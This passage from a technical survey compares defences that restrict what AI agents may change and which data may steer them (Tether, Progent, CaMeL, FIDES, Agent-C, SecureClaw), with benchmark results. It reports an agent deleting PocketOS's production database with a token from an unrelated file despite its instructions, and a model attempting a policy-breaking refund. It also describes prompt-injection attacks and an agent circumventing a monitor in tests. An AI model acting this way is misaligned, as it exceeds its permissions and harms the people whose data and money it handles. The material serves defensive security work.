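$$T' = T \sqcup \sigma(f), \qquad \sigma'(g) = \sigma(g) \sqcup T,$$

where $\sqcup$ picks the stricter of two levels. A summary of a sensitive file is therefore sensitive too, even if it shares no words with the original.

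System calls show that a process read one file and wrote another, but not whether data from the first went into the second. To be safe, Tether treats the second file as if it contains data from the first, which causes false alarms. For example, if an agent searches the whole disk for a word, the search opens secret files, and Tether then blocks further actions as if the agent had read their contents.

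Sistla and colleagues used Lean to prove that seven properties of their test policy hold for every possible sequence of permitted actions. One property is that data labelled Secret never leaves the local network. The proofs depend on Tether translating system calls correctly, which the researchers tested but didn't prove. When they told an agent to get around Tether, it succeeded in 40% of its attempts against an early version and in none against the third. One of the gaps they fixed involved hard links, which give one file two names, so aliasing is a problem for sandboxes as well as for declarations.

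They then replayed recorded runs of coding agents, some harmless and some with a hidden malicious task. For comparison, they used Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model reviews proposed actions:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto mode | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

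Auto mode missed attacks inside scripts, whose behaviour isn't visible in the command that starts them. Tether caught these attacks because it ran the scripts. Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 57 concerned protected files or outside servers that the task hadn't mentioned, so a user might have wanted those warnings.

The 100% covers only runs in which Tether can model every action. The researchers left out runs with background processes or database queries, which Tether can block but can't examine in detail. They also left out attacks that break no rule about files or data flow, such as malicious code in a file that the agent may edit. By their count, 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other would need a language model to judge the content. They refined the policy by running it on the benchmarks, so the false alarm rate could be higher on new tasks.

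Tether's test policy allows any action that no rule forbids, whereas a declaration blocks any change it doesn't list. The permissive default is practical for coding, but a forgotten rule lets an attack through. Tether also wouldn't help much with the refund assistant. If the shop's records are in a database, Tether could block the connection to it, but couldn't allow refunds while blocking promotions.

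### Finding a tool's effects in its code

Tether has to run a command to find out what it does. Adam and colleagues analyse a tool's code before anyone calls it, following every path to produce a list of effects. For the file-writing tool with the hidden metrics, the list includes a network write as well as a file write. Software on the user's side compares the list with the user's policy before each call, so it can refuse the tool when the user is working on confidential code.

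The analysis can't determine where a tool will write if the path is supplied in the call. By itself, it would have to reject a tool that can write to any path, even when the user only wants a change inside the project. So the tool's developer wraps each such operation in a small sandbox, which receives limits for that call. A second analysis verifies that the developer has wrapped every effect and that the tool's code can't alter the limits. For shell commands, the sandboxes use `try` and a proxy that restricts network destinations.

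The researchers tested a prototype in three scenarios, each with one version the user wanted and one with an unwanted effect. In the first, the agent saves a key to a settings file and edits the user's startup file. In the unwanted version, it puts the settings file in the wrong folder. The second scenario involves the hidden metrics. In the third, the agent publishes a project that may contain a secret key.

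| Protection | Wanted versions allowed | Unwanted versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox with fixed rules | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The fixed sandbox blocked the legitimate edit to the startup file and let out both the metrics and the secret key. The comparison illustrates well why limits should depend on the call, but it covers only three scenarios, all chosen by the researchers, so it can't show how often the method works. The prototype also received a suitable policy for each call, including whether the project contained a secret, and getting that policy is a hard part of the problem. The prototype handles only tools written in Rust, which is easier to analyse than Python or JavaScript. If the tool runs on somebody else's server, a full system would also need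 proof that the server runs the analysed code.

These effects are still broader than typed effects. The analysis doesn't track changes inside a database, so it might show that the refund tool writes to the database but not that the tool changes `customer_tier`.

### When to use one or both

A declaration can be enough when the model returns only data and the shop's own code makes every change, as in the refund assistant. The assistant runs no code from the model, so a sandbox would mainly guard against bugs in the shop's software.

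A sandbox can be enough for a coding agent that works on a disposable copy of a project, holds no passwords and can reach only a few trusted servers. A person should review the agent's changes before anyone uses the code.

An agent that writes programs to update valuable records needs both declared effects and a sandbox. The program should run in a sandbox with no network access and no database password, and its only output should be a list of proposed changes. The executor should run in a separate process outside that sandbox and hold the only account that can write to the records. The sandbox prevents the program from changing the records without going through the executor, as complete mediation requires. If the program exploits its interpreter but can't escape the sandbox, the attacker controls the proposed changes, but the executor still refuses any that the declaration doesn't allow.

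## How declared effects compare with least-privilege permissions

The principle of least privilege, which limits the damage a mistake or an attack can do, comes from the same 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder as complete mediation. A declaration applies this principle to variables and values. The refund assistant needs to set three variables and pay at most 100 dollars, so its declaration permits exactly that. Most permission systems control access only at a coarser level, such as a database account or a tool.

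### From accounts to values

Suppose the assistant works through a tool named `update_case`, which can write any field of a case record, including the customer's tier. The shop can limit the assistant at five levels of detail, and each level stops something that the one above it allows:

| Level | Permission | Stops | Still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The database account reaches only case records | Changing staff salaries | Deleting a case |
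| Tool | The assistant may call `update_case` but not `delete_case` | Deleting a case | Changing another customer's case |
| Argument | The case number must be that of the current case | Changing another customer's case | Promoting the customer to gold |
| Variable | Only the status, refund and note may change | Promoting the customer to gold | A refund of 150 dollars |
| Value range | The refund is at most 100 dollars | A refund of 150 dollars | A refund of 80 dollars for a 42-dollar parcel |

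Rules on arguments can enforce many of the limits in the last two rows, for example by restricting which field name the model may supply. But because they restrict only a tool's inputs, they fail when the tool changes more than its arguments show, as `set_refund` does when it promotes a customer to gold. A typed effect restricts the changes the tool makes to state.

### Rules on tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sets permissions for tools and their arguments. A policy is a list of rules that each allow or forbid calls to one tool under certain conditions. Progent checks the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows.

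Different tasks need different tools, so a language model writes the policy from the user's request and revises it as the agent learns more. Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent needs permission to read other emails and post the summary. One of those emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. The injection might also mislead the model that writes the policy into proposing a rule that allows the agent to send email.

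Progent guards against this by comparing each new policy with the old one. Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that policy $P$ allows. Progent applies a new policy $P'$ automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, checks for every possible argument that a revision only narrows the agent's permissions. Any other revision is an expansion and needs approval, so an attacker can't widen the permissions unless the approver agrees.

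With GPT-4o, Progent cut the success rate of attacks in AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. In Agent Security Bench, another set of injection attacks, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The approver accepted every policy expansion in both tests, which Shi and colleagues chose as a worst case, so the results measure how well the model writes policies, not how much the solver's check helps. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no AgentDojo attack succeeded.

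The experiments also support checking both tools and their arguments. With a simpler defence, which removed whole tools that the task didn't seem to need, more attacks succeeded and the agent completed fewer tasks. This defence could only block a tool completely or allow it with any arguments.

Progent assumes that the user is honest and that the attacker controls only the data that tools return. In the refund assistant, the user is the customer. If a model wrote the policy from the customer's message, a customer who asked for gold status might get a policy that allows the promotion. The shop should instead write fixed rules, which Progent also supports. A policy written by the model can't override a fixed rule that forbids a call.

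### A plan made before reading untrusted data

CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, prevents untrusted text from influencing which tools the agent calls. A privileged model reads the user's trusted request and writes the whole plan as a short program. While the program runs, a quarantined model with no tools extracts facts from untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains this design and proposes an extension.

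If the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a channel and send him a message, the plan contains only those steps. An injection in the channel can't add a payment, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL therefore tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the tags of the arguments. These tags are called capabilities in CaMeL, but they describe data and don't themselves grant access to anything.

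Nikolaou and colleagues give a rule that neither the recipient nor the amount of a payment may come from an untrusted source. Their extension checks such rules before the plan starts, by exploring every path through it. If a path breaks a rule, the model receives that path as feedback and can repair the plan. The check can also handle rules about a whole task, such as "close every ticket that you open". It sometimes rejects a safe plan, because it treats a loop as if it might run any number of times.

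*ACE*, by Li, Mallick and colleagues, extends this approach to apps that are themselves malicious. It drafts the plan before it reads the descriptions of the installed apps, so a false description can't add a step. It then matches each step to an app and checks where data would flow.

### Labels on data

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, lets the agent decide on each step as it goes. As Costa, Köpf and colleagues explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), every piece of data has an integrity label, trusted ($T$) or untrusted ($U$), and a secrecy label. Labels combine with $\sqcup$ as they do in Tether, so the strictest one wins. A consequential tool call, such as a payment, may go ahead only if

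$$\ell_{\text{call}} \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n = T.$$

Here $\ell_{\text{call}}$ is the integrity label of everything the model had read when it chose the call, and $\ell_1$ to $\ell_n$ are the labels of the arguments. A single untrusted argument blocks the call. A developer can relax this rule for particular arguments, for example by requiring a trusted recipient for a message but allowing untrusted text in it.

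Under this rule, an agent that reads one untrusted email can't make any consequential call afterwards. FIDES avoids much of this problem by storing the email in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have a second model answer a question about the email. If the only possible answers are yes and no, the developer can allow the answer in a consequential call, since an attacker can influence only one bit.

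In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none succeeded once the system enforced the labels. These are the shares of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
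| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Many of the banking failures were unavoidable under the policy, because the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file and the policy stops untrusted files from directing payments. Other failures came from the model's mistakes with variables. With o1, a stronger model from the same period, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

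Microsoft now includes FIDES in its Agent Framework as an experimental feature for Python. In its example, an agent sorts bug reports, and one report contains an instruction to read a file of passwords and post its contents as a public comment. The framework labels the file's contents as private, so it blocks the comment. If the report instead contains an instruction to overwrite a file, the framework blocks the write because the developer has marked the file-writing tool as one that untrusted content must not influence.

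If a developer forgets to label a tool's output, the framework treats it as untrusted and public. Treating unknown data as untrusted is cautious, but treating it as public lets an unlabelled password pass the secrecy check, so Microsoft is only partly right to describe this default as secure. The integrity check may still stop the leak.

### What may change, who may change it, and which data may influence it

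A declaration specifies what may change, a capability determines who can change it, and information-flow control restricts which data may influence the change. A system can meet one of these requirements and fail another.

Suppose an attacker's email claims that a 42-dollar parcel cost 80 dollars, and the model proposes an 80-dollar refund. The declaration allows the refund because it is below 100 dollars. A capability doesn't stop it either, because the assistant needs the power to set refunds, though it would stop a translation agent in the same system that had never received that power. An integrity label does stop the refund, because the amount came from an untrusted email.

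A declaration can also block a change that the label check allows. Suppose the model sees in the shop's own records that a customer has placed 20 orders, and tries to promote the customer to the gold tier. The label check passes because all the data is trusted, but the executor rejects the change because the declaration has no entry for the tier. If the model misreads a trusted order record and enters 80 dollars instead of 42, neither check detects the error.

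| Proposed change | Declaration | Integrity label |
|---|---|---|
| An 80-dollar refund, with the amount from an attacker's email | Allows it | Refuses it |
| A promotion to gold, based on the shop's own records | Refuses it | Allows it |
| An 80-dollar refund, misread from a trusted record | Allows it | Allows it |

Costa and colleagues acknowledge that models make mistakes even when all their data is trusted, and one of their tests contains an example. The user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large amount, which was trusted data, and changed the password without reading the untrusted payment description. The label check allowed the change because no untrusted data had reached the model.

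Strict labels would also block most of the refund assistant's work, because nearly every refund begins with a customer's message. The shop could avoid this by having a model output only the reason for the complaint and a program calculate the refund. The developer would then accept that reason despite its untrusted label, as a developer can with a yes-or-no answer in FIDES.

### Rules on the order of calls

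Some permissions should depend on what the agent has already done. Agent-C, a system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), keeps a record of every tool call and its result. Before each new call, it uses an SMT solver to check whether adding the call to the record would break a rule.

One rule for a shop's agent requires it to identify the customer before it opens an order. The lookup must have succeeded, and the order must belong to the customer it found. A rule that covered only the sequence of calls would be too weak, because somebody could identify themselves correctly and then ask for another person's order.

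Agent-C can correct a call while the model is still writing it. With an open-weight model, it can go back to the part that breaks the rule and have the model choose different tokens. Commercial providers don't expose enough of the model's internal probabilities for this, so Agent-C has their models generate the whole call again.

Unlike Progent, Agent-C was designed with hostile users in mind. In one test, a customer who paid by credit card demands a refund to a PayPal account and threatens to complain. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its system prompt but still tried to send the money to PayPal, and Agent-C blocked the attempt.

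With Agent-C, the share of conversations that followed the policies rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, both 2025 models. A system that blocks every violation should score 100%, so the change in task completion is more informative. The agents completed slightly more tasks, with the rate rising from 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

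### Approval of one exact request

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a two-stage process that stops a request from changing between the check and the action. Suppose an agent wants to email an invoice to a manager for approval. In the preview stage, a trusted gateway collects everything that determines the action, including the recipient, the channel, the user and the version of the invoice. It writes these fields in a fixed format and computes

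$$h = \text{HMAC}_k(\text{Canon}(\rho)),$$

where $\rho$ is the request, $\text{Canon}$ is the fixed format, and HMAC is a hash that only somebody with the secret key $k$ can compute. The policy engine approves or refuses that exact hash. In the commit stage, the executor computes the hash again. It sends the email only if the hash matches, the approval is recent and nobody has used it before. If the agent changes the recipient after the preview, the hash no longer matches.

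SecureClaw also limits what the agent can read. The gateway keeps the full invoice and gives the agent a short summary and a reference. As in PerMIT, the agent can pass the reference along but not read it.

Ma and Schmid consider an attacker who controls all the software that runs the agent, which is a stronger attacker than the one in the Progent tests. They made 25 attempts to get a bad request past the executor, for example by reusing old approvals or altering recipients. The executor refused them all and accepted four legitimate requests. The guarantee still depends on complete mediation, which means that every action must go through the executor.

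They also compared three of these designs on 629 AgentDojo attacks and 97 ordinary tasks, using GPT-4o-mini:

| System | Attacks succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 31.5% | 70.1% | 47.2% |
| Progent | 3.8% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 29.9% | 31.0% |
| SecureClaw | 0.6% | 60.8% | 56.6% |

The comparison probably understates what CaMeL can do. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and CaMeL needs a model that can write a correct program for the whole task. Ma and Schmid also had to adapt the other two systems to their test software.

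Newer models still need such defences. Without protection, 64.6% of ASB's 2,000 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna and 85.4% against Qwen3.7-Plus. None succeeded against either model with SecureClaw.

The four AgentDojo attacks that got past SecureClaw all used permitted actions. In three of them, the attacker chose the person or account affected, and a more detailed policy could have restricted that choice. *Guarded Commits* (2026) applies a similar method to human approval. It records the policy version and the evidence the person reviewed, then checks this record before carrying out the action.

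### The deletion of PocketOS's database

In late April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The details come mainly from the company's founder, Jer Crane. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the agent was running in the code editor Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task, it encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token gave full control over the company's Railway account.

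One request deleted the volume in nine seconds, without confirmation. It also deleted the backups, which were on the same volume. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* says that the company couldn't fully recover several months of data, but Financial Express reports that Crane later confirmed its recovery. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

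The simplest remedy would have been a token limited to managing domains. Railway would then have refused the deletion whatever the agent tried. Crane says Railway gave no warning of how much the token could do.

If the declaration had no entry for deleting volumes, the executor would also have refused the request, but only if the request had gone through it. An agent that can read a powerful token and contact Railway directly can bypass the executor. It can bypass Progent's rules, or an Agent-C rule that requires confirmation before a deletion, in the same way. SecureClaw would have hidden the token behind a reference if its gateway had recognised the token as sensitive. CaMeL's plan would probably not have included a deletion, because the agent turned to deletion only after the credential failed. In that case, the task would have stopped with an error.

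FIDES is the least suitable design for this case, because there was no attacker. The agent was working with the company's own files and systems. A developer would probably label these as trusted, and the integrity check would then have allowed the deletion.

### The cost of detailed permissions

All these rules depend on somebody writing them correctly. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantee depends on its policies and that people easily make mistakes writing them by hand. For example, the shop's policy allows a refund to an existing gift card in the customer's account, but the published Agent-C rule for refunds only checks that the name of the payment method contains "gift_card". Somebody else's gift card would pass unless the refund tool itself checks the owner.

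Systems with a separate policy for each tool have more places for such mistakes. *SPA* contrasts them with a single rule that compares labels everywhere. The single rule is easier to get right but can't express everything a shop may need.

Language models can write a first draft of the rules. Kamath and colleagues found that leading models can translate written policies into Agent-C's rules. In the Progent tests on ASB, most of the remaining failures with model-written rules involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Rules written by people who knew which tools to trust stopped every attack, but a model doesn't have that information unless someone provides it.

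A developer who is unsure whether a field is sensitive is usually better off protecting it. Ma and Schmid deliberately marked up to 20% of the harmless fields as sensitive. This caused no leaks, and the agents still completed about 82% of their tasks. Failing to mark sensitive fields did cause leaks. Before turning on enforcement, a developer can also use a dry run, which Microsoft's framework offers. The software records the actions it would have blocked, and the developer can check whether any were legitimate.

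Permissions also need to change with the work. If the shop starts offering store credit, the executor will refuse every credit until a developer adds an entry to the declaration. That delay is acceptable for a task that changes a few times a year, and it gives somebody a chance to review the new limit. The same delay would be impractical for a personal assistant that receives a different request every few minutes.

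In Progent's tests, 2.5% of attacks succeeded when the initial permission policy stayed fixed during a task. Accepting every policy update let the agent complete more tasks and reduced the attack success rate to 1.0%, because most updates narrowed the policy. Only 6% of updates expanded it, so asking a person to approve those wouldn't be much work.

Other systems ask for human approval more often. *SPIDES* (2026) uses labels to protect web-browsing agents, and it blocked every attack in tests on five models. It needed an average of 1.84 human approvals per completed task, and the test assumed that the person always recognises an unsafe request. Real users may start approving requests without reading them, which Costa and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. Prudentia, a successor to FIDES described in *APPA* (2026), shows the agent the labels and rules so that it can take them into account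 when planning.

How long an extra permission lasts also matters. Progent writes a new policy for each task, so a permission that a user approves for one task doesn't carry over to the next. PocketOS's token still worked when an agent found it during a task unrelated to domains.
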